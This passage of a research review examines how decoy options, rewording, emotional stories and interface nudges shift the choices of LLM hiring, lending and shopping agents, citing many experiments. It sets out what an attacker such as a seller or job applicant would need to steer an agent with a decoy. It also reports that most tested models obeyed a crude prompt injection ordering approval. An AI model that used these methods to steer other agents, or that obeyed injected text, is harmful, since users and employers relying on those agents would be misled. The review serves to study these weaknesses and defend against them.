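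The decoy made the target more likely to be chosen in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4, where the average effect was larger. Because the experiment measured the target's own probability of being chosen, these results violate regularity as well as independence. In one extreme case, with a particular ordering of the nurses, the decoy moved GPT-4 from almost never choosing the target to almost always choosing it.

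The target and the competitor each have nine years of experience in total, and the recruiter's instructions weight the two qualifications equally, so the decoy was breaking a tie. That is unfair to the competitor, but the employer gets an equally qualified candidate either way. The experiment doesn't show how much weaker the target could be and still win with a decoy's help.

Valkanova and Yordanov then tested the third candidate with every combination of qualifications to find which ones make a candidate work as a decoy. When the third candidate was better than one of the others, they stated in the prompt that the third candidate had no work permit and was therefore ineligible.

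| Position of the third candidate | What happened |
|---|---|
| Worse than the target on both counts, but not worse than the competitor on both | The target gained |
| Worse than the competitor on both counts, but not worse than the target on both | The competitor gained |
| Worse than both on both counts | Little change |
| Better than the target but ineligible | The target often gained, less consistently |
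| More lopsided than the target, such as 1 year and 8 years | The target gained as the compromise, mainly with GPT-4 |
| Eligible and the most balanced of the three | The target lost heavily with GPT-4 |

The decoy's best position also depended on the type of qualification. When both qualifications were measured in years, the decoy worked best if the target strictly beat it on both. When one was a degree, the decoy worked best if it had the same degree as the target. That explains the one failure with GPT-4, which involved a mechanical engineering job where the target had a PhD and the decoy had a master's. Giving the decoy a PhD too produced a clear effect. GPT-4, the more capable model, was easier to influence than GPT-3.5, in that it responded to decoys in a wider area of the map.

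With GPT-3.5, the decoy was more effective when its pronouns indicated the same gender as the target's, presumably because that made the two easier to compare. A long warning that explained the effect, gave a worked example and advised comparing candidates in pairs made no significant difference on average to either model. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for some jobs and slightly increased it for others.

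Each candidate in these experiments was described by only two numbers, and the model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not write out a comparison. A screening agent that reads full CVs and reasons about them is doing a rather different task.

### Products, search results and shopping interfaces

An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), is often cited as evidence that models fall for decoys when shopping. It tested whether the further training that produces instruction-tuned models creates human-like biases. Models chose between frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. The score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it. The table gives the scores in percentage points, separately for decoys meant to help the more expensive product and those meant to help the cheaper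 one.

| Model | Further training | Dearer product as target | Cheaper product as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | No | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Yes | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | Yes | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | No | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral | No | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Yes | +24 | −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that further training introduces or amplifies biases. The two other biases they tested support that well, but the decoy results are mixed. A model that picks at random chooses the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of about −17. The original GPT-3 scored close to that on both measures. A decoy effect should also help whichever product the decoy is meant to favor, but none of these seven models had a positive score in both columns. Flan-T5 apparently moved towards the cheaper product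 whichever one the decoy was meant to favor, which looks more like a preference for low prices that became stronger with three options.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) treats this evidence as firmer than it is. The paper models a market in which firms exploit four weaknesses of shopping agents, including susceptibility to decoys. It cites Itzhak and colleagues for that susceptibility, describes their result as consistent with shifts of 20–30% in human studies, and calls its own estimates of the harm a conservative lower bound. The mixed scores above don't support shifts that large for models in general.

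Decoys can also affect ratings. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, had nine models and 617 people judge the credibility of medical search results. Placing an obviously false result next to another piece of misinformation made the latter seem more credible, and this happened more widely in the models than in the people. Regularity doesn't apply to ratings, because a judge can rate every result highly. Still, someone who wants a reviewing agent to accept a dubious claim could publish an absurd version alongside it.

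Kevin Bösch's *Biased decisions of large language models (LLM): Computer control agents and the decoy effect* (2025) tested agents that have to find their way around a shop, which none of the experiments above did. Halimeh and colleagues, who include Bösch, say the result shows that the decoy effect carries over to agents operating a graphical interface. They don't give the size of the effect, and their own experiment didn't test decoys. Bösch's result is therefore a reason to expect some effect in shopping agents, but not a reason to expect a large one.

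### Tests on 2026 models

Few researchers have tested decoys on the models of 2026, and most recent work concerns independence rather than regularity. The closest to a decoy experiment is *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which checked several models against six basic rules of consistent choice. The models did well on most of the rules, and rarely had circular preferences. Independence was the weakest rule across all the models, and adding a strictly dominated third option systematically changed the odds between the original two. The size of the problem varied widely, from an index value of 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the older Llama 3.1 8B. This is evidence that inferior options affect choices, but not that a seller could predict how, because a change in the odds doesn't necessarily favor the option that beats the decoy.

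Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, did measure the direction of the effect. They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The tasks were sorting bank customers' messages, requests to an assistant and news stories into categories. For each text, they took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, added a third, and recorded how the odds between the first two changed. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model.

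Every kind of added label changed the odds by more than the normal variation between runs, even labels from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability. But the attraction effect did not appear. A label similar to the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability, whereas attraction would have raised it. The log odds shifted by about 0.10, enough to turn an even split into roughly 52.5 to 47.5. A label similar to the correct answer had no detectable effect when it came last in the list.

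Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The paraphrase received 12.4% of the probability, nearly all of it from the original wording, while the correct label's probability barely changed, from 65.6% to 64.0%. The odds of the correct label against the original wrong answer therefore rose from about 1.9 to about 2.7. Regularity held because no existing option gained probability. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a November test of another decision model, reports an effect in the same direction for options that resemble the wrong answer. It also found that in 22 to 38% of the model's errors on longer lists, the correct option would have won every one-to-one comparison.

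Category labels have no price or quality, so one label can't be strictly worse than another the way Alder's $990 laptop is worse than its $940 one. These tests therefore don't rule out an attraction effect in shopping, but they suggest that a lookalike can just as easily hurt the option it resembles.

Some changes are not obviously explained by resemblance or inferiority. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is. A model might give "very important" a probability of 84% when "not at all important" is among the answers, but only 75% when it is removed, even though the removed answer had almost no probability. Adding an answer that the model hardly ever picks can therefore make the most popular answer more popular, which violates regularity without a decoy in the usual sense.

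### What an attacker would need

A decoy has to be an option that the agent could choose, so the attacker must control a whole listing, application or bid, whereas an anchor requires only a place to put a number. A seller can easily add a listing, but someone who controls only a product review usually can't.

Valkanova and Yordanov point out that job applicants could submit a real CV and a fake, inferior one. They add that decoys could arise by accident, such as when a database holds a candidate's old and current CVs. To use a decoy, a company bidding for a contract would need a second bidder willing to lose, and sham losing bids are already a familiar form of bid-rigging.

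The attacker must also know something about rival products. Birch's laptop costs $900 and has an 11-hour battery, so Alder's decoy has to cost more than $940 and last between 11 and 14 hours. If Birch releases a 13-hour model at the same price, Alder's $990 decoy with a 12-hour battery is worse than both products and, judging by the hiring map, will have very little effect. Alder could guard against this by making the decoy only slightly worse than its own product, such as a $945 laptop with a 13.5-hour battery. That decoy would still outlast any rival with a battery life under 13.5 hours, so Alder wouldn't need each rival's exact figures.

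It is harder to know whether the choice is close enough for a decoy to matter. The hiring candidates were tied by design, and Devine and colleagues chose pairs of wines that customers bought about equally often. Alder can judge how close the choice is on a public marketplace, where it can see Birch's price, but it would have to guess in a sealed tender.

The decoy also works only if the agent considers it together with the target. A user's price limit of $950 would remove the $990 laptop before the agent compared it with anything, and scoring each option separately would stop the decoy from affecting the other scores. Having more options may also weaken the effect. In the broadband experiment, the decoy had a smaller effect with five options than with three. Devine and colleagues found that a wine gained more when it beat a larger share of the others, so a seller with many rivals might need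 several decoys.

None of this requires a false statement, and some companies already sell such products. In August 2023, Which? found that the broadband provider Plusnet was offering a 300-megabit package at the same price as its otherwise identical 500-megabit one. Alder would risk little by adding a decoy, because an agent that chose the decoy would pay $50 more for a worse laptop. A job applicant who invented a decoy candidate would take a bigger risk, because the recruiter might invite the fake candidate to an interview.

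## Experiments with wording and emotional content

Alder would need a second listing to use a decoy, but it can reword its repair rate or tell the story of the flood on its existing page. In some experiments, rewording has caused very large shifts in language models' choices. Experiments with emotional material have had conflicting results, partly because researchers gave the models very different decisions to make.

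### The disease problem

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths.

| Version | Certain programme | Risky programme | Share choosing the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
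| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. The standard they failed to meet is that two descriptions of the same facts should lead to the same choice:

P(choice, given description 1) = P(choice, given description 2).

A check of this kind is an invariance test. Someone who always prefers certainty passes, and so does someone who always gambles.

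In 2014, the first Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with human participants and found the effect again, at about half its original size. Anton Kühberger reviewed 136 papers in 1998 and found a small to moderate average effect that varied widely between experimental designs.

Researchers also dispute whether the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400, in which case the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the text specified exactly 200 and exactly 400, but Chick, Reyna and Corbin found in 2016 that it remained after similar clarifications.

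*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives an older example from Kahneman and Tversky that is less open to this objection. Some people imagined they had received $1,000, then chose between gaining $500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. Others imagined they had received $2,000, then chose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option left them with $1,500 and the gamble left them with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people took the sure gain in the first version but gambled to avoid the sure loss in the second.

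### Admitting and rejecting students

In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024), Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question changes language models' decisions. They had models act as admissions officers and judge student profiles. GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of students when asked whether to admit them and 78.0% when asked whether to reject them.

GPT-4 mostly answered "no" to both versions of the question. It declined to admit 62.5% of students in the first version and declined to reject 78.0% in the second. A consistent admissions officer who declined to admit 62.5% would have declined to reject only 37.5%. The result could therefore come from a general lean towards "no", even if the word "reject" made no student look better. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported such a lean in 2025. Most of the models they tested favoured "no" in moral dilemmas, and so reversed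 their advice when the question was reversed.

The cause makes no difference to the students, since their admission depends on the wording. But the operator, not the applicant, writes that question. An applicant could end a covering letter with "Is there any reason to turn me down?", which contains no instruction, but the experiment doesn't show whether this would work. Buecheler and colleagues tested and priced the kind of rewording that a seller does control, such as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it".

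### One vote, two descriptions

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found an even larger shift. They asked 82 models how they would vote if they were a living person and everyone had to choose A or B. People who choose A always survive. People who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. One version of the prompt describes the consequences for the individual, and the other for the group. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the individual version and 68.8% to the group version.

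Wang and Zhang call the versions logically equivalent. A line-by-line comparison mostly supports this claim, but each version leaves something unstated that the model must infer.

| Situation | Individual version | Group version |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | You survive | Everyone survives if most choose B; your fate is unstated if most choose A |
| You choose B and most choose A | You die | You die |
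| You choose B and most choose B | Unstated, but you presumably survive | Everyone survives |
| You choose B and the vote is tied | You presumably survive | Unstated |

On a natural reading, the two versions differ in outcome only if the vote is exactly tied, which hardly matters when all of humanity votes. However, only the individual version states that A is safe, and only the group version states that everyone can survive. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out the missing steps. Some of the shift may come from failing to infer the unstated outcomes, which is still an error, but a different one from having preferences that depend on wording.

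The vote also differs from Alder's repair rate because it involves other people. A is always safe, so the main reason to choose B is to protect others who choose it. The danger of choosing B depends on how many others choose it. If everyone reads the group version, and its mention of everyone surviving attracts people to B, then the wording is evidence about how others will vote, and a model that predicts this has a better reason to choose B. In that case, the 64.5-point difference doesn't measure error alone.

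The size of the shift varied greatly by developer. The table gives the share of all responses, including refusals, that chose B.

| Model family | Models tested | Individual version | Group version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85.0% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71.4% |
| GPT | 18 | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen | 15 | 4.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |

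Refusals make the effect look smaller than it is. In the group version, Claude models never chose A; they chose B, refused, or gave an otherwise unusable response. Without such refusals and unusable responses, B's overall share rises from 4.5% to 76.5%.

These figures come from 3,280 responses, but to only one pair of prompts. Wang and Zhang ran each model 20 times per prompt at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical each time, so the extra runs provide little evidence about how other rewordings would affect the answers. They also suggest that agents are more sensitive to wording when they can't communicate, but they didn't test any agents that could.

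### Treats and replacements

A shopping agent gets more context than a bare question. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested how such context affects 12 models, using a theory of human choice from economics. According to the theory, people first decide what kind of purchase they are making. Someone who sees jam as a luxury gives more weight to quality, and someone who sees it as a staple gives more weight to price. In symbols,

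value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price),

and the context changes the weights.

The models chose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. A sentence before the request suggested either indulgence or practicality. In one pair of sentences, the buyer had earned a small reward and wanted a treat, or was making an ordinary purchase. In other pairs, the buyer was considering an upgrade or replacing an old item, or was paying with a gift card or from a checking account.

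Every model chose the premium product more often after the indulgent sentence than after the practical one, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. The treat sentence had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248% over its practical counterpart, and the gift card sentence had the smallest, at 36%. The models already tended to choose premium products when given neither kind of sentence, so most of the difference came from practical sentences reducing premium choices.

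The models' choices shifted much as people's do, but apparently for different reasons, since the models didn't consistently reweigh price and quality as the theory predicts. Sun and colleagues varied the premium product's price and quality in small steps for the ten models whose internal scores they could read. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both predicted changes, less sensitivity to price and more to quality, while 12% showed the reverse of both. The models' choices were otherwise orderly, since all ten favored lower prices and higher quality in every context.

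Most of this is not an invariance failure, because a user who mentions wanting a treat has told the agent something about what to buy, and an agent that ignored it would be a worse assistant. Sun and colleagues also suggest that the models may be inferring the user's preferences. The exception is a pair of sentences about the shop, which describe either a curated page with staff picks or a marketplace page sorted by price. A seller or platform controls how the page looks. The page is evidence of the user's tastes if the user picked the shop, but not if the agent found it by searching.

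Examples about other products also affected the models' choices. In another test, Sun and colleagues gave seven of the models eight example shopping problems, with no choices shown, followed by a neutral problem. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all the examples were practical and 74% of the time when all were indulgent. An agent that has spent a session reading luxury pages might therefore spend more on an unrelated item, although here too the models could have treated the examples as evidence about the user.

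### Size and reasoning

In this experiment, neither size nor reasoning reliably made models less sensitive to context. The largest of three Gemma models was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, while the two larger Qwen models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive than the largest Qwen. Reasoning at length did not reduce sensitivity in any of the four Qwen models and increased it in two.

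*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports contrary results. It tested 45 models on 220 scenarios that psychologists wrote to cover eight biases, including framing. Models gave the biased answer in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, and greater model size reduced bias by up to 39.5%.

Bini and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results by separating questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer, from questions about preferences, such as how to trade off risk and reward. Larger and newer models did better on the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. But on the preference questions, larger and newer models more often gave the typical human answer, which economists count as irrational. Claude 3 Opus gave it on four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the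 older Claude 2 on one.

Six questions are very few, and all of these models are now old. The pattern still makes sense, because a more capable model is better at questions whose answers can be calculated, and how much a stranger would pay for better jam can't be calculated.

### Hardship stories

The best-controlled test of emotional stories found almost no effect. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, asked eight models to make decisions in healthcare, finance and education that depend on written rules. In one case, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 applies to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require 680, so the correct decision is to deny the application.

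Each case had three versions. One added an emotional story, such as the applicant's fear of losing their home. Another added an unemotional passage on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden, with a length within 10% of the story's. The third changed the facts, for instance by raising the credit score to 700. This version checked that the models responded to the facts, since a model that denied every application would also be unaffected by the stories. The models responded correctly to 82.2% of these changes.

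Chun and Elkins measured the difference in approval rates between the emotional and unemotional versions with Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. They found an h of 0.003. Near an even split, that is about 0.15 percentage points. They compare it with values of 0.3 to 0.8 for people, which would move an even split by about 15 to 36 points.

That comparison favors the models. The human figures come from other experiments on other tasks, and nobody gave these cases to loan officers or nurses. The closest human parallel Chun and Elkins cite is a review of 48 studies of jurors whom a judge had told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Such evidence is hard to put aside because it often does bear on the defendant's guilt, whereas the hardship stories deliberately contained nothing relevant to the decision.

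The original prompts also told the models that the stories were inadmissible, so the models may have ignored them only because they were instructed to. Chun and Elkins therefore removed the instructions to ignore the stories, and the effect stayed negligible. In another variation, they dropped the inadmissibility rules and presented the story as the applicant's own statement among the facts of the case. Approvals rose by 2.3 points, a difference that chance could explain. That variation most resembles a real application, but its result is less precise than the main result, so a small effect remains possible there.

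An extension to five immigration cases, where the law allows exceptions, found a shift of 0.8 points. A small trial of stories that a language model had rewritten to be more persuasive found no meaningful shift. Clear rules protected these decisions from sad stories, but when Chun and Elkins inserted a crude prompt injection that ordered the models to approve regardless, seven of the eight obeyed.

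### Emotional users

Short expressions of emotion also do little when a question has a correct answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) began questions from six standard tests with a sentence in which the user expressed happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" Accuracy usually changed very little, even when the wording went from "afraid" to "extremely afraid". The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's.

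DeepSeek scored 94.97% on school mathematics without an emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one before the question. Paraphrasing the question lowered the score more, to between 88.36% and 93.47%. All four models in this comparison showed the same pattern. But a paraphrase can accidentally change a mathematics problem, so these drops don't prove that the models misread equivalent wording.

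Averages close to zero can also hide effects that an attacker could use. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to pick the emotion most likely to help with each question. On all five tests where they tried it, the program matched or beat the average result of using one fixed emotion for every question. An attacker could presumably train a similar program to pick the most harmful emotion, but would need many questions with known answers and repeated access to the model. A seller with one product page may not have these.

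### Fear, anger and gambling

Experiments with gambles have found much larger effects. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models choose between options such as a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so a model that maximises expected winnings would take it. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, followed this rule almost exactly under neutral conditions. When the prompt told it to simulate fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Simulated anger made it accept gambles worth less on average than the certain sum.

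The paper's example of a model's reasoning suggests why these effects were so extreme. The model concludes that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear, so it is following a request to play a role. A webpage that told an agent to feel afraid would be closer to a prompt injection than to framing content.

Tak and colleagues also tested emotion without instructing the model to feel it, by adding a pattern associated with an emotion directly to the model's internal activations. Fear still made the model more cautious, but the effect was smaller, and the model continued to gamble more when the gamble paid better. This is better evidence that emotional content can affect a decision without an instruction. However, an outsider can't edit an agent's activations, and the experiment doesn't show that reading a sad page would have the same effect.

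The paper concludes that reasoning makes models more rational overall but also more sensitive to these emotional manipulations. A model that reasons can work out what a frightened person would do and then do it. Angry prompts led the model to recommend harsher punishments, but neither anger nor sadness consistently made it rely more on stereotypes.

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether moods affect learning. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 per draw and make money overall. The score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones.

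Each model first wrote a short scene meant to evoke an emotion without naming it, and this scene stayed in the conversation during the game. On average, emotion did not significantly change the four small models' scores, but anger had some effects in particular set-ups. When GPT-oss-20b kept notes on its strategy, anger made it less likely to recover from a bad first 20 draws. Anger also made a simpler agent built on Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, but it made the same design with GPT-oss-20b settle later.

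Ho and colleagues compared four models and three agent designs on several measures, with 18 games for each configuration. With so many comparisons, some differences would look significant by chance, and the reversal between models is another reason for caution. Their evidence that anger can matter is much weaker than their evidence that emotion has no large, consistent effect on this game.

### Traumatic stories

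In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) found that prompts designed to provoke anxiety made some models more biased on a test covering prejudices such as racism and ageism. Stronger prompts produced more bias. The effect seemed weaker in models that had probably seen the test during training.

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a standard human anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. Its score averaged 30.8 at the start, 67.8 after first-person accounts of trauma about 300 words long, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the account. Neutral texts raised the score less than any of the traumatic ones, so length alone doesn't explain the change.

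Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" only as a metaphor, and these scores don't show that GPT-4 felt anxious. A model that reads a first-person account of an ambush and then rates the statement "I am tense" may be continuing in the narrator's voice. The questionnaire also doesn't show that any decision would change.

Some of the same researchers later ran the shopping experiment that Franklin and colleagues cite, in which agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading traumatic stories. Whether that is an error depends partly on whose story the agent read. A user who describes a terrible week might want comfort food, but a stranger's war memoir gives an agent no reason to buy less healthy groceries.

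### Who seems to be speaking

All the experiments on emotion raise the same question of whether the agent should respond to the emotional text. An investment agent should probably choose safer funds for a frightened user, but not because a fund manager's webpage is frightening. The experiments differ in the source of the emotional text and in what they compared it with.

| Experiment | Who seems to be speaking | Text in the main comparison |
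|---|---|---|
| Chun and Elkins | The applicant | An unrelated passage of similar length |
| Zhao and colleagues | The user | No added sentence |
| Tak and colleagues, prompts | Whoever assigns the model its role | No assigned emotion |
| Ho and colleagues | The model itself | No added scene |
| Ben-Zion and colleagues | A survivor of trauma | No added story |

Only Chun and Elkins put emotional material where an agent would usually find untrusted content, in text from someone with a stake in the decision. They are also the only ones in the table whose main comparison controls for length, and they found almost no effect. The large effects in Tak and colleagues' experiments came from prompts that a well-behaved model might take as its user's wishes. None of these experiments compared the same story in the user's message and on a third party's page, so none measured how much the source matters.

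Stories can also carry information that the researcher didn't intend. A hardship story might make a lender sympathetic, but it also suggests that the applicant is short of money. If a model responded to both, the two effects could cancel out, making the model look indifferent. Chun and Elkins reduce this risk by using rules that make such information irrelevant, but an agent choosing borrowers without fixed rules would have good reason to consider it.

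### Do explicit rules protect a decision?

One explanation for the conflicting results is that decisions are harder to shift when explicit rules govern them. The hardship stories had almost no effect on decisions with fixed thresholds, and emotional sentences barely affected mathematics, which has its own rules. The large shifts came in votes, gambles and choices about premium products, where the prompt gave the model no rule for choosing.

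But emotional content doesn't always affect decisions that aren't governed by rules. The players in the Iowa Gambling Task had no rule for choosing a deck, and emotion had no average effect on their scores. They did have a goal and regular feedback, which may have protected them in a similar way. Tak and colleagues also found no reliable effect on stereotyping, which was a matter of judgment.

The relevant difference may be how certain the model already is. Sun and colleagues found that context had the most influence when a model was nearly indifferent between two products. This is partly arithmetic. If a story adds 0.5 to the log odds of approval, an approval rate of 50% rises to about 62%, but a rate of 99% rises only to about 99.4%. But Sun and colleagues also measured the change in log odds directly, and it too was smaller when the model started out more certain.

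A rule usually makes a model more certain, so the two explanations often predict the same result. Their predictions differ when a rule is vague or the facts are hard to classify. For example, a rule to approve applicants with "stable income" might do little to prevent steering when the applicant is a freelancer. Conversely, an agent with no rules would still reject a laptop that was worse than the alternative and cost twice as much.

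Chun and Elkins didn't separate these explanations, because they removed the instructions to ignore the stories but kept the rules that settled each case. A direct test would give a model the same mortgage application and the same story twice, once with the 680 threshold and once with a request to judge whether the applicant is a good risk. It would also need applicants whom the model considered borderline without the story. The choice between Alder and Birch is borderline in this way, since no rule sets the value of three more hours of battery life.

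## Agents making choices in simulated games and shops

In most of the experiments so far, a model received everything it needed in one prompt and answered immediately. But a shopping agent decides which pages to open, what to check and when to stop, so framing content can affect what it learns as well as what it picks. Researchers have built games and mock shops to study this, and in two of the studies people did the same task as the agents.

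### A game of hidden prizes

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested 14 models on a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023) designed for people. The player sees a table with a row for each type of prize and a column for each basket. The table shows what each prize is worth but hides how many of each prize a basket holds. The player can reveal one cell at a time, usually for 2 points, and then picks a basket. Here is a small example with every cell revealed.

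| Prize | Basket 1 | Basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 3 points | 5 | 9 |
| Worth 8 points | 4 | 6 |
| Worth 19 points | 6 | 2 |

Basket 1 is worth (3 × 5) + (8 × 4) + (19 × 6) = 161 points, and basket 2 is worth 113. A sensible player would look at the 19-point row first, because it usually affects the totals most. Revealing both of its cells costs 4 points, so a player who then stopped and took basket 1 would score 157. In the real game, picking at random earns 150 points on average and the best strategy earns about 184.

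The models played a text version and used commands to reveal cells and select baskets. Each played 300 to 340 rounds per nudge with each of three prompts: plain instructions, a request to think step by step, and 12 example rounds that people had played. There were four nudges:

- Default: before any searching, the game offers the basket with the most prizes, whatever those prizes are worth, and the player accepts or declines it.
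- Suggestion: the game recommends a random basket and reveals its largest cell for free, either at the start or after the player has made a first choice.
- Highlight: cells in one randomly chosen row cost 1 point to reveal, while the others cost 3.
- Optimal nudge: six cells are visible from the start, and a mathematical model of human decision-making picks three of them to be as useful as possible.

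In the example above, the default would be basket 2, which has more prizes than basket 1 (17 versus 15) but is worth much less. Across many rounds, though, the basket with the most prizes tends to be a good one.

### How people and models responded

| Behaviour | People | Models that clearly differed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the default | 88% | 94–100% in seven models |
| Chose an early suggestion | 35% | Higher in eight models |
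| Chose a late suggestion | 25% | 42–77% in many models, but 13% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% in o3 Mini |
| Looked first at the highlighted row when another row was worth more | 57% | 83–100% in eight models |

Three of the strongest reasoning models, GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on any of these measures. People chose the default basket 51% of the time without the nudge, so the nudge changed that rate by 37 percentage points.

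Following a nudge was sometimes a reasonable choice. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted every default. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, an earlier version of the study, report that these four models averaged 179.5 points in the default rounds and people averaged 174.9, a difference that chance could explain. Accepting the default saved the models the cost of searching, but they would presumably have accepted a bad default too.

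The suggestions also carried some information, even though the game picked the basket at random. In one sample round, the game pointed out that basket 6 held eight prizes worth 19 points each. That made the basket worth at least 152 points, compared with 150 for an average basket, so taking it without searching would have been reasonable. Some models accepted late suggestions less often than early ones. Some drop is sensible, because a player who has already searched has usually found a decent basket. People's acceptance fell as well. Cherep and colleagues, however, treat the drop in the models' acceptance as a sign that timing alone steered them.

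The same caution applies to the "misleading" highlights, which were discounts on information. If the most valuable row is worth 16 points and the discounted row 13, starting with the discounted one may be a good idea. People's average score rose from 168 points without highlights to 175 with them, counting useful and unhelpful highlights together.

The scores give better evidence of a problem. With random suggestions, people earned 171 to 174 points and most models earned 137 to 166. Several of those models also scored lower than people when there were no suggestions, so the nudge explains only part of the gap. The optimal nudges tested whether better information led to better choices. People's scores rose from 163 points when all the visible cells were random to 175 when the nudge was optimal, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini scored between 130 and 138 whatever the game revealed.

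Many models also searched oddly. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely revealed any cells, so it had little information besides the nudge. GPT-4o Mini often paid to uncover whole rows or columns, and Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured cells on the left or along diagonals. Asking the models to think step by step changed this little. The human examples made some models search more like people, but they were still sensitive to nudges.

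### The price of extra reasoning

Cherep and colleagues then varied how much reasoning GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet could do. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults. Acceptance fell as reasoning increased, and at the medium setting all three models accepted the default less often than people did. GPT-5 chose early suggestions 64% of the time with minimal reasoning and 60% with low reasoning, compared with 35% for people. At the medium setting, it no longer differed significantly from people. But Gemini 2.5 Pro followed unhelpful highlights more often when it reasoned more.

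In the default rounds, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run with low reasoning as with minimal reasoning, and more than 100 times as much with medium reasoning. Cherep and colleagues estimate that an operator whose agents make thousands of decisions a day could pay hundreds or thousands of dollars a month for the extra reasoning. It brought little benefit in these rounds, because accepting every default already earned as much as people did. It was more useful when the nudge was unhelpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 were the only models that still matched people's scores when the game made random suggestions.

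Reasoning may also change which nudges work. In the grocery experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, it weakened the effect of preselected defaults but strengthened that of social cues. An operator who wants to save money may instead use a decision model, which picks an option without writing any text. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) tested three decision models, which cost 60 to 280 times less than language models, and found that they followed nudges too.

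In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Manuel Cherep says developers may be able to detect and remove attacks. But he says nudges will always exist, so agents need training to decide well despite them.

### Pairs of products in ABxLab

Unlike a prize basket, a pair of headphones has no known value. Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models in ABxLab, the mock shop introduced earlier. In each trial, the agent had to put the better of two products in the cart, and either product's page might include one of the ten test phrases.

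The researchers set up the 50 product pairs in three ways. In the unmatched condition, the two products came from the same category, with ratings within 10 points on a 100-point scale and prices within 50% of each other. For the second condition, the researchers picked new pairs with identical ratings. For the third, they kept those pairs and edited the pages to make the prices identical too. The table shows the average effect of the ten phrases, in percentage points.

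| Chooser | Unmatched | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
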